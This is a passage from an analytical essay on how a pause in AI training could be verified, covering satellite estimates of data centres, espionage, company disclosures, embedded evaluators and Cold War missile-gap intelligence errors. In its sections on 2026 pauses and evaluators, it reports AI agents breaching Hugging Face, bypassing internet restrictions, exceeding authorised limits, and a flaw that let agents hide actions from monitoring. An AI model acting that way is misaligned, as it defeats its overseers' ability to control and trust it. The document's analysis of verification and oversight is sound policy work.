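A national total doesn't show how large a single training run could be, either. CSIS argues that the important figure is how many chips one developer can bring together. Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch calls the world's largest AI data centre. But CSIS also cites reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres, so the capacity of a country's biggest site isn't a firm limit on the size of a run.

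Better methods make compute an even weaker guide to capability. Chan describes some that Chinese developers have worked on because they are short of chips, such as attention mechanisms that need less calculation and number formats with fewer bits. Suppose such improvements cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. After a two-year pause, a developer would need about 11,000 chips for a run that takes 100,000 today. It would need 25,000 if the compute required fell by half each year, and 4,000 if it fell to a fifth. A developer could discover many of these improvements in small experiments that a pause might well allow, and it wouldn't have to publish them. Under a fixed limit on training compute, developers could therefore train more capable models every year, and foreign analysts would struggle to estimate the size of the improvement.

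### What a data centre looks like from above

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. Epoch AI therefore usually starts its estimate of a site's size with the cooling equipment. According to its *Methodology*, analysts identify the type of cooling in high-resolution images, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. From that they work out how much power is available to the computers, then use the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

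Analysts can check the result against a site's backup generators and the substations that connect it to the grid. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimated from size alone that a new substation at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis could supply about 150 MW. This matched the local utility's announcements.

Images can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the builders of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. At Colossus, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permits for 15.

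Epoch's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the comparison figure where one was available. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it on the same cases. In its broader analysis, Epoch found that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and that product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two. Confusing two kinds of equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

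Estimating computing capacity from power adds further error, because analysts have to guess which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives another site in Inner Mongolia 30 per cent more power than Horinger but 52 per cent more computing capacity. This is probably because Epoch assumes the VNET site uses only Huawei's 910C chips, while Horinger also has the older 910B.

Satellite images taken over several years let analysts follow the progress of the site at Horinger. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. In an image from June 2025, coloured blurs on some of the cooling fans indicated that they were turning, and Epoch concluded that the first building was operating, at 42 MW. Water vapour was visible above the towers in March 2026. In May, Epoch judged from moving fans and cars parked outside that another building was working, and by August a third had brought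 the site to 170 MW. Buildings there have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. If China began a similar site after a pause had started, American analysts who knew where to look would have a long warning.

Satellite images show much less about a data centre once it is built. FAS considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than operations, and poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown. Parked cars show that staff have come to work, but not what the chips are being used for.

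### Finding a hidden site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five national technical means for detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. It also suggests ways to evade each one. A state could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. The state could also pay through shell companies, use older or domestically made chips, and tell as few people as possible about the project.

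Wasil and colleagues don't estimate how likely a hidden site is to escape detection. They hope that combining methods will help, since one may catch what another misses. Three methods that each had an even chance of finding a site would all miss it one time in eight if their failures were independent, but they wouldn't be. A data centre inside a power plant, for example, would be hard to pick out by either its electricity use or its heat, so adding the second method might gain very little.

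The closest thing to a measured detection rate is Epoch's estimate that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. This differs from the chance of finding a hidden site because Epoch prioritises large data centres, has concentrated on the United States, and is mostly tracking owners who aren't trying to deceive anyone. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should find more, although a government determined to hide a site would make the search harder. Federal Reserve staff used Epoch's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque (Federal Reserve, 2026).

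Analysts disagree about how hard it would be to hide a large site. Epoch AI argues that massive chillers make one easy to identify. CSIS thinks China could hide large clusters in existing industrial sites, such as aluminium smelters, where heavy power use would look normal. Epoch's argument is stronger for new, purpose-built sites, but Epoch has found exceptions even in the United States, where standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. National electricity statistics wouldn't be enough to detect a hidden site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 2.5 per cent of China's power capacity, so a site like Horinger would use roughly one part in 7,000 of that capacity.

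Better training methods would also make hiding easier. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 106 MW, while the 11,000 that might do the same job after two years would need about 12 MW. FAS warns that data centres below 50 to 100 MW may occupy existing buildings and lack the features analysts look for, and Epoch admits that many small sites could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Searches could therefore become less reliable as a pause goes on.

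### Training or serving users

A publicly known site can still be hard to interpret, because the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. In September TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said the chips were for serving users and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. If so, the site would be compatible with a pause on training, but a satellite image couldn't confirm how the chips were being used. Epoch knows of training-related work at VNET's Ulanqab campus because the company has described it, and can say only that ByteDance is "possibly" the owner and user of the chips there.

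The type of chip sometimes helps show whether a data center is training models or serving users. The H20 is slow at arithmetic for its generation but has fast memory, so ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than the H100 for serving users. A hall full of H20s would probably be used for that. But an analyst would have to learn the chip type from some other source, and most AI chips can do both training and serving well enough.

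Steady power use might be another clue that chips are training a model, since a training run continues around the clock while people ask fewer questions at night. An operator can easily defeat this test by running permitted work at night. Training also overlaps with serving users, because in reinforcement learning, a stage of training where a model improves by trial and error, chips spend much of their time generating answers. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations, and they list software-level breaches among those that national technical means are poor at identifying.

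Epoch estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far, so an owner who really did stop training there would be unlikely to leave the chips idle. Epoch also expects the site to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028. If a training pause began now and China kept to it, American analysts could still see Horinger's capacity rise by almost three-quarters, and some would probably take that as a sign of cheating.

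Cheating could be just as hard to see. A developer that secretly used a tenth of Horinger for 90 days could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, without changing the site's total power use.

Satellites would be more useful if the two governments agreed to shut whole sites or stop building new ones, because analysts could look for turning fans and construction cranes. Analysts would need frequent images, though, and Epoch's page on Horinger lists only seven high-resolution ones. If a data centre stayed in use, they would still need agreed inspections or tracking devices on the chips.

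## What can espionage, leaks and company statements add?

The people who schedule jobs on an AI company's chips know which jobs are training a model. Some of their colleagues know how an unreleased model did in tests, how large the next training run will be, or whether managers have ordered a halt. To learn any of this, a foreign agency needs a source inside the company or a statement from the company, because satellite images and customs records don't show it.

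An insider may know things long before the public does. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, but outsiders didn't read about them until late August.

Inside evidence of a pause often shows only that someone gave an order, and orders can fail. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI training run continued after an alert that the company had expected to stop it automatically. There was confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A spy who had copied only the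 rule about automatic stops would have wrongly concluded that the run stopped at the alert.

Insiders are most valuable for judging a rival's intentions, because outsiders tend to assume that the rival wants what they want. Lohn (2026), who leads a research team at Georgetown University, warned a congressional commission against this mistake in April in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants its cheaper models to reach as many users as possible. If he is right, China might give up less by pausing than American officials think, and a well-placed source in Beijing could tell them this.

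### How inside sources fail

A human source can answer follow-up questions, but only about what his job lets him see. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), an advocacy brief, recounts that a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. The engineer wrote software for Google's supercomputing data centres, and prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 files in about a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Someone in a job like that could tell an agency which large runs were using a site, but he might also report in good faith that a frontier run had stopped there, without knowing that it had moved to another site.

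Sources' motives can also distort their reports. A spy who is paid for news has a reason to find some, even when little happens during a pause. Agencies have sometimes had excellent human sources, such as Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who passed missile secrets to the West, but they can't count on having one when a pause begins.

Hackers can copy job records, test results and internal messages, so they don't depend on anybody's memory. But the network they break into may not hold the latest records, and the documents may have been planted to mislead them. AI developers already plant false material to deter copying. Lohn told the commission that code leaked from Anthropic in the spring contained a routine meant to poison models that try to copy its product. A company that expected intruders could leave them false training schedules to look compliant or further ahead than it was.

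Intercepted communications reach an agency quickly and in fragments. Mahmood cites Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that spied on American politicians through broadband providers in 2024. A message saying that "the big run is down" could mean a pause, a crash or a repair, and the next message, which would clarify it, may be encrypted. People who suspect they are being monitored can also say things they want the listener to hear.

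Defectors and former employees can explain at length how a company works, but their knowledge stops on the day they leave. An engineer who left OpenAI in the last week of September could have said truthfully that the company had paused its frontier training, but this was out of date by 1 October. Defectors also want to seem useful to their hosts, which tempts them to exaggerate.

An agency can use leaks to the press without spending anything, but the person leaking decides what to reveal. A manager might leak news of a pause to calm regulators, or news of a breakthrough to attract investors. Even accurate stories can mislead readers about causes. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presented the company's September pause as following its disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But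 OpenAI's own report attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September.

An agency can reduce these errors by comparing sources, but only if the sources are independent. For example, an informant may repeat a newspaper story that the reporter heard from the informant's colleague, whose phone the agency is tapping. The informant, the newspaper and the phone tap would then give the analyst three reports that all come from one person.

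### American and Chinese laboratories as targets

Lohn described American AI developers as relative upstarts that have little experience with sophisticated espionage and whose business often depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. They also hold lists of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which makes them even more attractive to hackers.

Former officials made similar points to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had taken resources from it since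 2001. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

These witnesses described how exposed the companies are, but that doesn't show that China can read their training schedules. Mahmood goes further and repeats a joke among AI researchers that their company is the leading Chinese laboratory, because China is probably spying on all of it. He also reports that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal model weights (the trained parameters). Both the joke and the belief come from a 2025 report based on interviews with employees. Employees may be good judges of their company's weak security, but they would rarely know about an undetected theft.

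An alleged case of spying from October shows what an insider might be after. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Reuters' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. According to the FBI's complaint, he installed the device on or about 28 September, and OpenAI said a team that searches for surveillance equipment found it on 30 September, Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports. OpenAI has seen no sign of improper access by him to model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't specify what he may have wanted to do with any recordings, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

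A microphone in a meeting room can pick up plans and decisions, though not a model's weights. A foreign agency could learn more about a pause from such a recording than from a year of satellite images. That week, OpenAI had stopped its frontier training and not yet restarted it, but nothing in the reports suggests that the pause was the target.

Chinese laboratories look like harder targets. Mahmood cites a report that researchers at DeepSeek had to hand in their passports, which makes it difficult for them to defect or even talk to foreigners. China's press is also much less likely to publish a leak about an unreleased model. But the public record exaggerates the difference. American prosecutors announce the spies they catch, while American agencies keep their successes in China secret, so outsiders can't tell how well American spying there is going.

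If the asymmetry is real, American agencies might have little idea whether Chinese developers were still training, even with access to China's open models. Chinese agencies would have a better chance of overhearing an American decision to stop.

### Why checking a pause looks like stealing a model

Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer wants only to confirm that an American company has stopped a training run. He needs a stolen password for its computing cluster, a way to read the job records and a way to send out what he finds. Someone trying to steal the model would start in the same way, and the two intrusions would look the same to the company's security team. Even if the officer had no plan to steal anything else, his superiors could order him to take the model's weights a month later, which a satellite photographing the data centre could not do.

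Stealing an unreleased model is sometimes the best way to check what it can do. Lohn pointed out in April that Anthropic's Mythos wasn't available for testing, so China would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. A pause with a capability trigger would give each government the same reason to steal every unreleased model in the other country.

A company could sometimes infer an intruder's purpose afterwards from how much data was taken. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, while a year of job records might take up a thousandth of that. But a company that catches an intruder early can't make this inference, and letting the theft continue to find out its purpose would be reckless.

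Governments have tried before to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable spying by its purpose. Lohn recalls hopes, around Barack Obama's 2015 meeting with Xi, that China would stop hacking for commercial gain and limit itself to targets Washington considers legitimate. He hears less optimism about this today. An AI laboratory would be an especially awkward case because, during a pause, its training schedule would be a matter of national security, while its models would still be valuable commercial property.

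In April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Because the White House already suspects theft, it would probably not believe that a Chinese hacker had broken in only to look at the schedule.

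### How outsiders learned of the 2026 pauses

Companies can't lawfully bug each other's offices or break into each other's networks, so a developer that wanted to match a rival's pause would depend mostly on the rival's announcements, the press and what new recruits mentioned. None of the pauses of 2026 was reciprocal, but they are a fair test of how much one company can learn about another.

On 7 August, OpenAI told reporters that it would slow development of its upcoming model Astra and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

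OpenAI disclosed a broader pause on 18 August, after it had ended. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, in the past tense and without dates, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did the Astra work that met the new security rules. OpenAI didn't say whether pretraining had stopped. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and according to its September post, *Path to Astra*, that hold ended on 28 August. OpenAI also disclosed that it had restricted some internal use of its frontier models immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, about a month before the announcement.

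News reports of the August pause differed on how much had stopped. Heath (2026) wrote in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused "frontier training efforts". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that it had paused "some aspects" of training, which is closer to OpenAI's own account. A rival that saw only TIME's summary would have believed that OpenAI had stopped much more than it had.

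The September pause was wider. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use, but only for its most capable models. OpenAI told the public about the pause on 25 September. It resumed on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

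Even the length of the September pause is uncertain. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, counted from 20 September. But OpenAI had described the wider pause as a later decision, so that pause may have been several days shorter. Anyone who relied on the announcements would have thought it lasted 28 days, from 25 September to 23 October, although training restarted after the first six. A rival that had matched the pause and waited for OpenAI to announce its end would have stayed paused three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

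The next stop became public on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI still had the model. A competitor could reasonably read the story either as a sign of restraint or as a sign that OpenAI had something stronger in reserve.

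Anthropic's halts were also partial. In mid-August it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause some training environments while training the same model in others. But a reader of the August headlines would have thought only OpenAI had stopped anything.

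For most of this, the public had only the companies' statements to go on. Lying would have been risky because both companies were preparing to go public, and investors could sue over false statements. But OpenAI left a wrong impression for three weeks just by waiting to announce that it had restarted.

Companies can also be wrong about their own activities. In October METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. If agents can start work that the company's monitors miss, an honest statement that everything has stopped might be false.

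### What evaluators and employees could confirm

Evaluators embedded in the companies could check such statements. In September Amodei pledged to give them the kind of access an employee has, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

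Anthropic has done more to carry this out. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

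Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

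*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks on the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date.

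thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators are there for short pilots, can't read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to some of its staff. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This last gap matters most here, because a promise to pause would be one of those commitments.

METR's project at OpenAI comes closest to checking a pause. It will sample checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. If the checkpoints carry reliable dates, METR could see when the training run that produced them stopped and restarted, but it would learn nothing about other runs.

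METR could probably do more at Anthropic, for example by asking to see the largest jobs on every cluster. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six can't audit a frontier laboratory and that whatever they don't get to will go unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a pause is a much smaller job. Six people could read a list of the biggest training runs every week, though they would have more trouble making sure the list was complete.

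METR now has some access to both companies, so in principle it could tell each that the other was keeping to its pause without revealing any secrets. Both companies would have to ask it to, and OpenAI would have to give METR access to more of its systems. Companies also worry, with reason, that evaluators' reports could leak trade secrets.

Employees could report a secret training run even if evaluators never saw it. Suppose 200 people know about the run, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18 per cent. Whether a rival learns of the run could therefore depend heavily on how the company treats its staff.

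Recent events at OpenAI have probably made employees less willing to speak. In October the company fired three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

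Whistleblowers can also raise false alarms. An engineer who sees a large job on the cluster may not know that it serves customers, or that the agreement allows it.

Researchers who change jobs are another source of information. American AI researchers often move between companies, and a recruit might know that a former employer had restarted training weeks before it said so. The new employer can't lawfully ask for trade secrets, but it would notice if a rival's pretraining specialists all began looking for work. Few people now move between Chinese and American laboratories, and fewer will if developers hold their researchers' passports. An American agency trying to learn whether DeepSeek had stopped training would probably have no embedded evaluator to ask and hardly any former employees to interview.

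## How did the bomber gap and missile gap estimates go wrong?

For most of the 1950s, American intelligence agencies had hardly any sources with access to Soviet weapons programmes. Twice in that decade they predicted a large Soviet force that didn't appear, first of long-range bombers and then of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). These predictions led Americans to fear a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union pulling ahead. The analysts were skilled, and some of their evidence was very good. They went wrong mostly by using evidence about one thing, such as the size of a factory or a successful test, to estimate another.

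### The bomber gap

In 1954 American air attachés in Moscow first saw the Bison, a heavy bomber that seemed almost as capable as the American B-52. On 13 July 1955 they counted 28 Bisons at the Aviation Day air display, in one formation of ten and two of nine. Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviets must have built about twice as many Bisons as they had flown. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

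The attachés may have counted the same planes more than once. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the period, the Soviets apparently flew ten aircraft around the reviewing stand in different formations. Spectators seemed to see at least 20, which analysts could double to infer a fleet of up to 40. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed the trick.

The air display seemed to confirm a larger calculation about the Fili plant in Moscow, which built all the Bisons. Americans couldn't go inside, but they could watch planes leave its runway. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German wartime photographs and calculated how many bombers it could build if it used the space efficiently. They then assumed that it had two shifts of workers, that output would rise with experience, and that the Soviets would open a second plant once the first reached peak output.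 The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate concluded from these assumptions that the Soviet Union could have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

This reasoning was reasonable if the Soviets were building bombers as fast as they could. Analysts thought they were because American studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit its presumed targets. The factory calculation gave roughly the same number, so the two estimates seemed to support each other. But neither the factory's capacity nor a guess about Soviet goals showed how many bombers the plant was making.

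CIA economists led by Ed Proctor found better evidence in the planes' tail numbers. The Air Force assumed that the plant built Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. Other markings indicated when the plant had made each plane, and there was too little time between batches to build planes with the missing numbers. The plant therefore seemed to build only five at a time, which meant about half as many bombers as the official estimate. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

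The economists won the argument only after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In Kaplan's account, the agencies could then drop the big bomber projections without giving up their view of Soviet aims, because they now expected the Soviets to attack with missiles. He gives the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, little role in the bomber dispute, which depended on evidence from factory markings.

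By February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 135 heavy bombers in the middle of that year, about a quarter of the 500 they had once predicted. The figure includes both the Bison and the Bear, another long-range bomber, and comes from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a National Intelligence Estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. It was an estimate of bombers in service, not a production record, but by then the agencies had good information on both production and air units.

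### Five hundred missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test. Two days later a U-2 photographed the test range at Tyuratam, Kazakhstan. In the CIA's special estimate of December 1957, the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have their first operational force, of up to ten prototype missiles, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They had previously expected this in 1960 or 1961, according to *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a CIA briefing written the day after the estimate.

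The most alarming number of the period was 500 Soviet ICBMs, and accounts differ on when the agencies expected them. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who reviewed the episode in 1968, attributes the number to the December estimate and gives the date as mid-1960 to mid-1961, according to a summary of his review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). Kaplan instead cites an estimate of 12 November 1957 and gives the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed. Stoertz is probably more reliable, because he had worked on Soviet estimates at the time and attached key documents to his review. A secret history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, also links the 500 to the December estimate.

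Kaplan thinks Air Force Intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The matching numbers make this plausible, but analysts who still assumed the same Soviet goals and American targets could also have reached 500 again by honest calculation.

In their early forecasts, the agencies counted missiles. From February 1960 they concentrated on launchers, the ground installations that fire missiles, because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. Analysts later worked out how many launchers the Soviets actually had in those years.

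| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | Estimated Soviet force | Later count of launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 (from Stoertz) | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 ICBMs | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 launchers | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 50 ICBMs (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers | 4 |
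| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 launchers | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. In June 1961 the agencies estimated the force that existed that month, and they were still too high by a factor of at least 12. If the two countries had agreed to stop building once the Soviets had 50 launchers, Washington would have concluded in June 1961 that they had reached that number. Three months later, with better evidence, the agencies correctly forecast the size of the Soviet force two years ahead.

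### Good evidence about the wrong thing

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, described the evidence behind them in a note of February 1961 for the CIA director's briefings. The agencies had detected almost every successful ICBM and space launch from Tyuratam. From these they could estimate the missile's range, guidance, accuracy and reliability, and outside scientists had checked their conclusions. But Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, and for a less important weapon they would have waited. Kent concluded that they had to give numbers for ICBMs because these were the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

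Stoertz adds that defence planners pressed for figures because they had to decide what the United States should build. Once the agencies agreed to supply a number, they had to derive it from things they could see or calculate.

One method was to estimate how many missiles a factory could make. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961), the agencies reasoned that one large plant, which they hadn't identified, could build 10 to 15 ICBMs a month after a start-up period of about 18 months. It could therefore have finished 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After subtracting missiles for tests and space launches, they estimated that 125 to 200 were left for military use. Similar reasoning had shaped the range of forecasts in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter trace the low end to the output of one plant and the high end to the output of two.

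The analysts also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need. In the February 1960 estimate, they concluded that 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Building a force that large would have required a crash programme, and there was no sign of one. The agencies therefore assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a smaller but still substantial force, able both to deter an American attack and to strike first. They warned that their answer depended heavily on assumptions about Soviet planners. Although they had lowered the number, they were still basing it on what they thought Soviet leaders ought to want.

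Soviet leaders probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which the Americans called SS-6s. The missile worked well in tests, but it weighed about 500,000 pounds, used super-cooled fuel that couldn't stay in it for long, and needed a railway line and an enormous amount of equipment at each launch site. The Soviets preferred to wait for a smaller missile. American analysts knew how cumbersome the SS-6 was, but assumed that a government with a working ICBM would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter call this mistake the major flaw of the February 1960 estimate, although they add that the continued testing was the strongest evidence the analysts had.

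The slow pace of Soviet missile testing was a clue that the estimates were too high. A panel of outside experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 by late August. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped describing it as a crash effort. The panel still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. The analysts adjusted their old estimate, but they might have done better to question its basis.

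### Searching for launch sites

The agencies made their most thorough search for Soviet launch sites in early 1960. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, ordered it after an angry Senate hearing. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites that it hadn't shared with the committee responsible for missile intelligence. The committee's chairman had to request the list formally, even though he was an Air Force colonel. By 4 April a working group had examined about 95 places and could confirm only one launch site, the test range at Tyuratam. It classed no sites as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and it thought the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

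The search hardly changed the agencies' minds. In a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, they conceded that an exhaustive re-examination had failed to establish how many missiles the Soviets were producing or to identify an operational unit outside the test range. They still believed series production was under way because of the time since testing began, the success of the tests and the faster rate of firing since early 1959, all of which were evidence about development.

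The analysts had understandable reasons to discount the empty search. U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Soviet security was extremely tight. According to Stoertz, they decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean there was no deployment. That is logically correct, but an empty search can still make a large force less likely. How much less likely depends on the chance that the search would have found such a force if it existed.

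Suppose the Soviets had ten launch complexes, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being detected, independently of the others. Analysts would find none about 35 per cent of the time, so an empty search would be weak evidence against such a force. If each complex had an even chance of being detected, they would find none only about once in a thousand searches. In early 1960 the chance of detection was probably closer to one in ten than to one in two. By September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas best suited to ICBMs, and a large hidden force had become very implausible.

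Some of the missing evidence should have worried analysts earlier. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated from American experience that the Soviets would need numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, to build a force of 500 missiles. A project that large should have left traces that analysts could find without a U-2 flying over the right railway line. According to Parkinson and Potter, limited U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had found a launch site, but not why these other signs were missing.

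The June 1961 estimate is the clearest example of the problem. From direct evidence, the agencies thought the Soviets had at least two to four operational sites, each probably with four or six launchers. That makes 8 to 24 launchers, almost exactly the range they adopted in September. But in June they raised the estimate to 50 to 100 launchers at 10 to 15 sites to allow for what they might have missed.

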